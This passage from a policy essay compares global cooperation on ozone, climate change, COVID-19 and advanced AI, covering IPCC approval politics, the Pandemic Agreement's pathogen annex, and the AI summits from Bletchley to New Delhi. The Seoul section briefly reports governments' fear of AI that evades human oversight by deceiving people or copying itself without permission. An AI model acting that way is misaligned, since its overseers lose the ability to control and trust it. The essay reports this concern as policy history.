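None of these accounts explains India and China very well. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that this was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution. Countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of CFCs. But poorer countries were using more CFCs each year, and if they stayed outside the treaty, factories could move there.

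The 1987 protocol let developing countries increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years, then gave them another ten to halve it. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, a threat that grew as more countries joined. India and China still did not sign. India worried about depending on foreign companies for the new technology, and those companies wanted to protect their patents.

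In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, with more time for developing countries. They also created the Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of switching. For example, if a refrigerator factory costs $10 million to build for CFCs and $12 million for a substitute, the fund pays the extra $2 million. Developed countries also promised to transfer the best available substitutes quickly.

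The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other large countries joined, which in practice meant India and China. (Sunstein gives a starting sum of $400 million.) China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to the Stimson Center, contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, with nearly $1 billion more budgeted for 2024–2026. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund. A decision needs two thirds of all votes and a majority of each group, so neither the donors nor the recipients can control the fund alone.

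India and China may never have thought ozone loss as urgent as the Americans did, partly because ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer in people with fair skin. They still had good reason to join, because the fund paid for the switch and the trade rules penalised countries that stayed out.

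## Climate change: agreed science and disputed urgency

Governments have agreed on the science of climate change in more detail than they ever did on ozone depletion or acid rain, but they still disagree about how soon they must act and who should pay. Carbon dioxide, the main cause of climate change, comes mostly from burning the coal, oil and gas that supply most of the world's energy, so cutting emissions affects nearly every industry and household. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, covered a small group of chemicals that a few dozen companies made.

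### How the climate panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Every five to eight years it reviews the published research on the causes and effects of climate change and the possible responses. Governments and other organisations nominate the authors, who are volunteers, and a board of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 700 authors worked on the sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, and that thousands of other experts reviewed it.

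Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). Governments then comment once more on the Summary for Policymakers, a short document for ministers, before their delegates meet the authors to approve it.

Governments can endorse text in three ways, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. They approve the summary line by line, adopt the longer version of the final synthesis one section at a time, and accept the thousands of pages of underlying chapters without negotiating the wording.

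Every decision needs consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The authors can refuse any wording their chapters do not support. In practice, a government can soften a finding or keep it out of the summary, but it cannot easily insert one the authors think is false.

The result is a text that all the governments have accepted. Buck and colleagues note that delegates to UN climate talks usually do not question it afterwards, and *The Politics of Approval* traces approved sentences into ministers' speeches, press coverage and the negotiations themselves. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the text gets its credibility from the scientists who write it and its legitimacy from the approval meeting. This is partly why several writers want a similar panel for AI.

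### The argument over one sentence in 1995

In November 1995 delegates and scientists met in Madrid for three days to approve the summary on the physical science. Five years earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had thought scientists were unlikely to detect a human effect on the climate beyond doubt for a decade or more. A group of authors led by the American scientist Benjamin Santer now believed they could see one. Greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both, and the measurements looked more like the greenhouse gas pattern.

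Saudi Arabia and Kuwait tried to weaken the text. The Independent's *Global warming is here, experts agree* reported at the time that they feared losing oil sales and relied heavily on briefings from two American lobbying groups. Much of the argument concerned one sentence, which had 36 possible versions. Delegates had to decide whether the "balance", "weight" or "preponderance" of evidence "suggests", "indicates" or "points to" a human influence that is "appreciable", "detectable", "measurable" or "discernible".

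According to the National Center for Science Education, the delegates cancelled their dinner break, the translators went home, and the meeting was still going at midnight, half an hour before the building closed. Bert Bolin, the IPCC chair, proposed the word "discernible", which everyone could accept. The delegates agreed that the balance of evidence "suggests that there is a discernible human influence on global ...".

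The delegates reached agreement by accepting more cautious wording. *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final Fifth Plenary*, a critical commentary on the meeting, says that the Saudi wording prevailed in the last few hours despite overwhelming support for alternatives. It adds that the delegates approved every word separately and lost sight of the document as a whole.

But the weak sentence was useful because the Saudis had accepted it. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had used a footnote to dissent from another sentence, and later asked for its removal. A minister elsewhere who knew nothing about climate models could reason that the evidence must be at least this strong, since two oil exporters could have blocked the sentence and had not. In July 1996 the American government cited the assessment when it endorsed binding limits on emissions.

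Approval did not protect the scientists from outside critics. After the Madrid meeting, Santer revised the underlying chapter in response to the discussion there and comments from governments. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, accused the scientists of corrupting peer review.

Governments keep other findings out of the summary. In 2014 they removed figures that showed emissions by countries' income group, because some feared the grouping would be used against them in negotiations. In 2023 Finland wanted the latest synthesis to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

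Such deletions are unusual. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive drafts of the summaries and found that government review and approval usually made them longer, by 17 to 53% in recent assessments. The text shrank mainly on politically sensitive subjects where delegates could not agree. Approval therefore seems to work worst on questions of responsibility and money, where governments most need a common account.

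It is also slow. Governments plan to take stock of progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028, but they may not have the panel's next assessment by then, as its timing was still uncertain in October 2026, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

### Stronger findings, weaker promises

The panel became steadily more certain that people were warming the planet. The table shows its main finding on causes beside the next important agreement between governments. The percentages are the panel's own definitions of its terms.

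| Year | Finding on human causes | Next agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection unlikely for a decade or more | 1992: rich countries aim to return emissions to 1990 levels |
| 1995 | A "discernible" human influence | 1997: the Kyoto Protocol requires rich countries to cut emissions by about 5% on average |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" (at least 66%) caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 2001: detailed rules for Kyoto, without the United States |
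| 2007 | "Very likely" (at least 90%) | 2009: voluntary pledges at Copenhagen |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" (at least 95%) that humans were the main cause of warming since about 1950 | 2015: the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet | 2021: a promise at Glasgow to "phase down" coal power |

Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 60% between 1990 and 2021. Over the same period, governments' promises to limit emissions became less binding, although many more countries made them. The Kyoto Protocol set limits only for rich countries, while nearly every government made a pledge under the Paris Agreement.

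Each year UNEP compares governments' pledges with what is needed to meet the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C, and to 1.5 °C if possible. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main figures from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, published in October. On current policies, the world would be 2.8 °C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation. Warming would reach 2.6 °C if governments kept their pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1 °C if they also met their longer-term net-zero targets.

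UNEP thinks warming will unavoidably exceed 1.5 °C by more than 0.1 °C. To keep the overshoot as small as possible, governments would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15%. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, so even if governments met their pledges, annual emissions in 2035 would be 17 to 20 billion tonnes too high. The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in 2026, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

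### How 1.5 °C became the goal

At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, more than a hundred small island states and poor countries asked for warming to be limited to 1.5 °C. The large emitters settled on 2 °C. The islands got only a promise that governments would review the goal by 2015 and consider tightening it.

The half degree matters a great deal for small islands. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that UNEP expects the 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise likely by 2050 to double flooding in the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. Salt also gets into the drinking water, and a country can become unliveable this way well before it is under the sea.

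The review included a Structured Expert Dialogue, in which negotiators questioned more than 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors, in face-to-face meetings between June 2013 and February 2015. Two facilitators, one Chinese and one Swiss, wrote the final report, so no delegation could delete any of it. They concluded that governments should stop treating 2 °C as a safe level of warming and treat it as a last line of defence. They admitted that the science on 1.5 °C was thinner, but still advised keeping warming as low as possible.

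The dialogue gave the islands' demand scientific backing, but they also needed other countries' support in Paris that December. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped assemble a coalition of rich and poor countries that eventually included the European Union and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits its members to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

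A less flattering explanation is that the large emitters accepted the islands' temperature goal because it required little of them. No country had to raise its pledge, and the existing pledges would have allowed roughly 3 °C of warming. At the United States' insistence, governments also recorded that the article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. Both explanations are probably right.

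The 1.5 °C figure proved more useful to the islands than its critics expected. In Paris, governments also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, and approved its summary in South Korea in October 2018. The report found that 70 to 90% of tropical coral reefs would decline at 1.5 °C and more than 99% at 2 °C. To stay at 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

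Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. The delegates could not agree and dropped the text. The conference later welcomed the report's "timely completion" instead.

All four governments had joined the consensus on the summary in October, though the Americans said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Line-by-line approval therefore binds governments less than its defenders sometimes claim. But in Katowice the four didn't offer different figures for coral or emissions. They were trying to avoid the pressure to cut emissions faster that would follow from welcoming the report.

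Mid-century net-zero targets spread quickly after 2018, and many governments cited the special report. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated 1.5 °C as the main temperature goal governments had agreed, in an opinion Vanuatu had campaigned for. States with tiny emissions and almost no power had changed the shared standard for how much warming is dangerous, but they could not make the large emitters act on it.

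### Who pays, and when

Cost is one reason that agreement on the science did not produce a shared sense of urgency. Sunstein found that the United States would gain far more than it paid under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, but that the reverse was true of Kyoto. Estimates he took from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put Kyoto's cost to the country at $325 billion and its benefits at $12 billion. The estimates are old and probably miss some of the damage from climate change, but the contrast with ozone is large. In July 1997, before the Kyoto talks had finished, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

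Developing countries could use the same data in reply. The United States has produced nearly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1850, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), and the gas stays in the air for more than a century. American senators focused on where emissions would grow, while Indian negotiators focused on who had caused the warming so far, so more research on the atmosphere could not have settled their argument.

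The harm is also distant in time. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that deep cuts in emissions would take about twenty years to produce temperatures clearly different from those under continued growth. A politician who raises fuel prices today will almost certainly be out of office before anyone can measure the benefit.

Economists who accepted the same climate science disagreed about urgency, mainly because they used different discount rates. The discount rate had hardly affected the case for protecting ozone. In 2006 Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, recommended deep emissions cuts at once, while William Nordhaus preferred to start gently and tighten later. When Nordhaus put an assumption like Stern's into his own model, the best carbon price for 2015 was about ten times higher.

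Climate change also has no obvious deadline, because serious harm will not begin on a single date. UNEP estimates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's level add about 0.1 °C to peak warming, so any delay does some harm, but late action still helps. Parts of the climate system may have thresholds, such as a level of warming that would cause an ice sheet to collapse. Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds are, and experiments suggest that such uncertainty about a threshold makes people less willing to cooperate.

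### Party politics and the American withdrawal

In 1992 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, supported the UN climate convention, and the Senate approved it 92 to 0. The evidence for climate change has become much stronger since then, but Republican and Democratic politicians now disagree more about it. A 2022 Pew Research Center survey found that 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans considered climate change a major threat to the country.

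Ignorance of science does not explain the division very well. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues published a survey of about 1,500 American adults that measured their knowledge of science, their skill with numbers and their cultural outlook. People who scored higher on science and numbers were more divided over climate change, with each cultural group further towards its usual view, and were no more worried on average. A survey cannot prove what caused this pattern, but it gives little support to the hope that clearer explanation would close the gap. Party politics is also only a partial explanation, because countries where the main parties agree on climate change have missed climate targets too.

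The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, President Donald Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the climate convention and the IPCC, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). No other country has ever tried to leave the convention. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

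The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, so the Trump administration stopped taking part. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) reports that American officials missed the panel's sessions in March and October 2025, the first they had missed since 1988. The government nominated no authors for the next assessment and paid nothing in 2025, after providing about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. American scientists are still nominated through other channels, and 55 of the authors work at American institutions, but unless the government returns it will have no say in the wording of the summaries.

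Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the bodies on the list wasteful, badly run, captured by interests opposed to America's, or a threat to American sovereignty. These are mostly complaints about legitimacy. The panel could address the developing countries' early complaint by recruiting more of their scientists, but it has no similar remedy for a government that participated fully and no longer wants to.

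The Trump administration also rejects the science. Trump has called climate change a hoax, and the Environmental Protection Agency has reversed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. UNEP's 2026 report includes a US statement that the government "does not endorse or agree with its analysis or conclusions", according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

The practical effect may be smaller than the symbolic one. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that it "makes little difference", since Trump had already announced total disengagement the year before. However, the United States had by far the largest increase in emissions among the six largest emitters in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

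### What governments stopped disputing

Defenders of the panel can reply that it was never likely to produce urgency on its own, but slowly changed what governments could credibly deny. Saudi Arabia is the best example. In 1995 its delegates disputed whether anyone could detect a human influence on the climate. In August 2021 they joined the consensus that this influence was unequivocal, and that October the country announced a net-zero emissions target for 2060. By 2023 its delegates were arguing about whether to name fossil fuels in a summary. Later that year Saudi Arabia accepted a UN text calling for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems.

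The panel deserves only part of the credit. Over the same years, heatwaves and floods became harder to ignore and clean energy became cheap. Scripps News reports that solar capacity has grown seven times faster since the Paris Agreement than forecasters expected. The Saudi government plans to sell solar power and hydrogen, so it also has less reason to dispute the causes of climate change than it would if it sold only oil.

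Policy has also changed a little. In 2025 UNEP lowered its projections of warming by 0.3 °C from the year before, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, though a third of the drop came from a change of method. The outlook worsened again in 2026 because of the American withdrawal and higher estimates of past emissions. The panel probably did the most to end governments' argument about the causes, but cheaper technology has done more to bring emissions below earlier forecasts.

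## COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

Climate change harms countries slowly and unequally, whereas COVID-19 reached almost all of them within a few months. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. It later estimated that nearly 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. If a disaster felt everywhere is enough to give governments a common view of a danger, COVID-19 should have given them one.

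### One disaster, several lessons

Governments largely agreed on the stakes. After 2020, hardly any denied that a new disease could cross the world in weeks, fill hospitals and halt trade. They eventually drew on this experience to define a "pandemic emergency" in international law. Under the text WHO (2025) published, an outbreak qualifies if it needs a coordinated international response and is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely between countries, overwhelming health systems, and badly disrupting society or the economy. WHO can therefore declare an emergency before hospitals are full.

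But within months governments disagreed about what had gone wrong. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin of the virus. In May China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because farmers were selling it too cheaply. A team of international and Chinese scientists studied the virus's origin in Wuhan early in 2021 and judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. The United States and thirteen other governments complained that the team had lacked full access to the original data, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that every hypothesis remained open. That July China rejected a second phase of the study that would have included audits of laboratories. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group still lacked information it had requested from China, although it thought the available evidence favoured a jump from animals.

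The origin of COVID-19 matters for prevention because a government that blames animals will want to monitor farms and wildlife markets, while one that blames a laboratory will want stricter rules for research. European governments had settled their argument about sulphur by measuring it at their own stations, but most of the evidence about the first cases was in one country, whose government had reasons to withhold it.

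For many poorer countries, the main lesson of the pandemic was that rich countries would get vaccines first. Rich governments had ordered most of the early supply, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with roughly three quarters in high-income countries. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many governments banned flights from southern Africa. An African health minister could reasonably conclude that sharing information about a disease would lead to penalties and would not help their country get vaccines.

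The other main dispute was over WHO's role. President Donald Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave the organisation, and President Joe Biden cancelled the notice in January 2021. Some opponents of lockdowns came to fear that a new treaty would let WHO impose them.

### From the decision to the vote

On 1 December 2021, days after the Omicron flight bans, the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of WHO's member states, agreed to negotiate a pandemic agreement. Governments also began amending the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on how states report and respond to outbreaks. The United States initiated the amendments, according to Burci (2026) in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*.

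The amendments went faster. Governments submitted more than 300 proposals and adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* lists the main additions as a new alert level called a pandemic emergency, a principle of solidarity and equity, and a mechanism to coordinate funding. No parliament had to ratify them. Any government that had not objected by 19 July 2025 was bound from 19 September, as South Centre (2025) explains. The United States and Italy rejected the amendments, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*, and a few other countries did the same.

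Negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline for finishing the pandemic agreement. A WHO draft from that September highlighted text in green if they had reached initial agreement on it and in yellow if they were close, and much of the remaining text was in brackets. Even the green text was provisional, because they were working on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

Negotiators worked for more than 24 hours on the last day of talks in April 2025. According to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), the final dispute was over technology transfer, which some countries wanted to keep strictly voluntary and others wanted to make more obligatory. The finished text provides for transfer "as mutually agreed", which presumably means a company can still refuse. The BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* noted that WHO's members had concluded only one earlier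 agreement of this type, on tobacco in 2003.

The assembly was expected to pass the agreement without a vote, but Slovakia insisted on one in committee on the evening of 19 May 2025, as Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* recounts. The committee voted 124 in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions: Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. The other 59 of WHO's 194 members, including the United States, did not vote. The full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next morning.

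IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* reports that the abstaining governments' reasons ranged from the lack of consensus to worries about sovereignty. The drafters had tried to address those worries with Article 22, which denies WHO any authority to change national laws or to require travel bans, vaccination or lockdowns (WHO, 2025).

The vote did not bind any government to the agreement. Governments cannot sign it until the assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, which they had not yet written in May 2025. The agreement takes effect only after 60 governments have ratified it.

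### Viruses in return for vaccines

The annex is meant to set up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get a fair share of the vaccines, treatments and tests that others develop from them. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of its output as it is produced. It would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need.

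But this works only if the manufacturer participates. A company can design a vaccine from a genetic sequence without handling the virus, as the makers of the first mRNA vaccines did in January 2020. If it can download the sequence anonymously, it can make the vaccine without promising anyone a dose. The country that shared the sequence cannot take it back, so it has given up its bargaining power before anyone owes it anything.

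Developing countries therefore want users to sign binding contracts before they get access. Richer countries have argued for anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the EU and other industrialised countries warned that blanket contracts from the earliest stages of research could slow the work, burden small companies and push scientists to get their data elsewhere. In an outbreak, a few weeks' delay in sharing a sequence might cause more deaths than a fairer contract would prevent.

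More than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. They wanted the annex to contain the full contracts, rather than set minimum terms and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer later.

In July 2026 the African Group and the EU each proposed a design for the whole system. Under the African model, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data, and users would get access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU model would use common rules to connect existing laboratories and databases, with different kinds of access for different users. Both models include binding contracts, and both give each sample a permanent identifier so that people could trace a sequence back to its country of origin. Buder writes that the models differ over when the duty to share benefits begins and whether users must register.

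These disagreements are about the remedy. Both sides accept that the next pathogen could be terrible and that scientists will need quick access to it. European negotiators remember how fast open data produced a vaccine, while their African counterparts had to wait a long time for it and have not forgotten the delay.

On 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave the negotiators another year. When talks resumed in September, nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening raised contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reported that the ninth round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no annex. Governments planned three more sessions in early 2027 and hoped to finish by May. They would still have to sign and ratify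 the agreement after that.

### The American withdrawal

Trump ordered the United States out of WHO again on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025), accuses WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and lacking independence from its members' political influence. It also says the United States paid far more than China. Trump told the State Department to stop negotiating the pandemic agreement and the amendments, and American negotiators missed the final talks that April.

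The United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. Secretary of State Rubio and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said in *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* that WHO had withheld information that could have saved American lives and had followed an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests". The United States left with more than $130 million in unpaid dues, according to DW.

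The American complaint is mostly about legitimacy, as it was with the climate panel, and does not deny that pandemics are dangerous. The order that began the withdrawal also told officials to "fortify biosecurity" and find other partners to take over WHO's work. Other critics agreed with some of the facts behind the complaint. In 2021, an independent panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency about a week sooner, but it concluded that governments should give the organisation more money and more power to investigate outbreaks.

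Kennedy and Rubio rejected the amended regulations in July 2025 in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (2025). They objected, among other things, that the amendments promoted WHO's ability to help with "equitable access" to health products. For most developing countries, that was the purpose of the amendments. Tedros replied that the amendments respected national sovereignty and that WHO could not order lockdowns (The Standard, *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*). His reply addressed one of the American objections but hardly touched the distrust of WHO itself.

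### How quickly the urgency faded

Attention fell well before WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023. Pew Research Center found that 78% of Americans considered dealing with the coronavirus a top priority for their government in January 2021. The figure fell to 60% a year later and 26% in January 2023.

Funding began to fall at about the same time. In March 2022, two years after WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, leaders in the US House of Representatives dropped $15.6 billion of COVID-19 spending from a budget bill to get it passed, including about $5 billion for other countries. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence. Governments adopted the pandemic agreement in May. The same day, they approved a core WHO budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, less than the $5.3 billion that WHO's planners had proposed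 in February, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

The budget is weaker evidence of fading concern than it looks. The United States had been WHO's largest contributor, and other members could not easily replace its money when it left, though they did agree to raise their compulsory fees by 20%. Britain had come to worry more about Russia, but it had not decided that pandemics were unlikely.

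By the autumn of 2026, negotiators in Geneva showed little urgency. Tedros had warned in July that "the next pandemic will not wait," but in September a few delegations said governments had agreed there was no reason to rush because so much depended on getting the details right (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). That may be sensible, since poorer countries would have to live with a bad annex for decades, but governments probably would not have given the same answer in 2021.

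The risk of another pandemic does not fall as people stop thinking about the last one. If the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 were 2% a year, there would be about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5.5) of at least one between December 2021, when governments decided to negotiate, and May 2027, when they hope to finish the annex. Governments' sense of urgency seems to have depended more on their memory of the harm than on the likelihood of another pandemic.

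### What the shock made possible

The agreement and the amended regulations almost certainly would not exist without COVID-19. On a more generous reading, the pandemic may have done all that a shock can do, which is to give governments a limited time to adopt ideas that are already available.

Earlier outbreaks fit this pattern. In 1995 governments asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations, but the work moved slowly until SARS spread from China in 2003. Governments adopted the new version two years later. In 2011 experts who had reviewed the response to a flu pandemic recommended an emergency fund of about $100 million. WHO's members created one in 2015, after Ebola had killed more than 10,000 people in West Africa.

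The bargain over pathogens is also older than COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia was refusing to send bird flu samples abroad because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that it could not afford. After four years of talks, governments adopted a framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts with WHO and can promise it part of their output. The new agreement extends much the same idea to other diseases, but even with this precedent, its negotiators ran out of time to settle the terms.

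How much governments achieved after COVID-19 depended partly on the form of the rules. The amendments to the existing International Health Regulations bound every government that didn't object, so they were in force less than six years after the emergency began. The Pandemic Agreement was a new text that each country must ratify to be bound by it, and governments postponed its most contested part until most of the pressure had gone. People who want to use the next shock would probably do better to have a detailed draft ready, preferably as an amendment to rules already in force.

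A shock is not always necessary, though. Tobacco kills people steadily, without any single dramatic event, but WHO's members concluded a convention on it after decades of research. Governments had also begun working towards an ozone protocol before the ozone hole became known.

Shocks can also damage cooperation. COVID-19 gave governments a reason to strengthen the health regulations, but it also caused disputes over China and WHO. The United States, which had started the amendment process, cited those disputes when it rejected the amendments, so it will not be bound by them in the next pandemic.

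## AI summits and scientific assessments, 2023–2026

Governments began negotiating about advanced AI before it had caused any disaster comparable to COVID-19. In late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, brought 28 countries and the European Union together for a summit at Bletchley Park. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. About three times as many governments backed the joint statement in New Delhi as at Bletchley, but by then it no longer included the warning about catastrophe.

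### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments wrote that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they mentioned unintended problems of control. The United States and China both signed, as did India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. Because they signed publicly, each government could see that the others had acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm.

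The agreement was also shallow because the signatories did not say how likely a catastrophe was or how soon anyone had to act to prevent one, though they called understanding the risks especially urgent.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers were more specific. They wrote of "severe risks" and described two of them: AI that helps people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Before the next summit, they also planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the statement. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

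The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. Its statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. The signatories praised the earlier summits' safety work and called for AI to be safe and trustworthy, but did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. China signed, while the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that the statement did too little on national security and gave too little practical clarity about global governance.

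A year later, in New Delhi, governments agreed on a declaration mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, with some general language about security and trust. The United States, Britain and China all signed. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Summit | Extreme danger in the common text | Who backed it | Who held back |
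|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | None of the countries present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades oversight | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | About 60 governments and international bodies | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | More than 85 countries | No leading AI power |

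Agreement therefore deepened only once, in Seoul, and that lost China's signature. Later agreements had more signatories but less substance. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) had warned that a narrow focus on the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries more afraid of missing out on the technology, including China and France. A broader agenda would bring those countries in, they wrote, but might make Britain and the United States worry that other governments were diluting the discussion of risk.

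American politics also changed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) compares the speeches of two vice presidents. At Bletchley, Kamala Harris wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole. In Paris, JD Vance said he had not come to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity."

The vague summit texts may still be of some use. The 1979 acid rain convention was also vague, but it helped because governments kept meeting and measuring pollution under it until West Germany was ready to act. The AI summits, however, have no permanent staff or common measurements, and each host has largely set its own agenda. The most lasting product of the Bletchley summit was a scientific report.

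### How the International AI Safety Report is made

At Bletchley, the British government commissioned an assessment of the risks of advanced AI, with the other participants' support. It chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as chair. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

Bengio and a team of writers review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well anyone can prevent it. They can use sources that have not been peer-reviewed, because much important AI research never goes through a journal. They judge each source by its originality, its influence, and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. A panel of advisers nominated by governments comments on the drafts but does not approve the text, whereas governments do approve the climate panel's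 summaries. Pouget and colleagues noted that Britain wrote the rules of procedure alone and gave the chair the final say.

The International AI Safety Report can describe disagreements among experts without having to negotiate a consensus. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Advisers can also put objections on record. Ireland's adviser complained of the interim version that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative".

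The drawback is that a government can nominate an adviser and still ignore the report. The presence of a Saudi adviser on Bengio's panel is therefore not evidence for other governments, unlike Saudi consent to the climate panel's 1995 sentence.

Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers for the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists the same three organisations and 29 of those countries, including China but not the United States, where the companies behind many of the leading models are based.

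More than 100 experts contributed to the report in 2026. The loss of one government weakened it as evidence of what governments jointly believe, though it did not obviously make the science worse.

### The UN panel and the vote of 117 to 2

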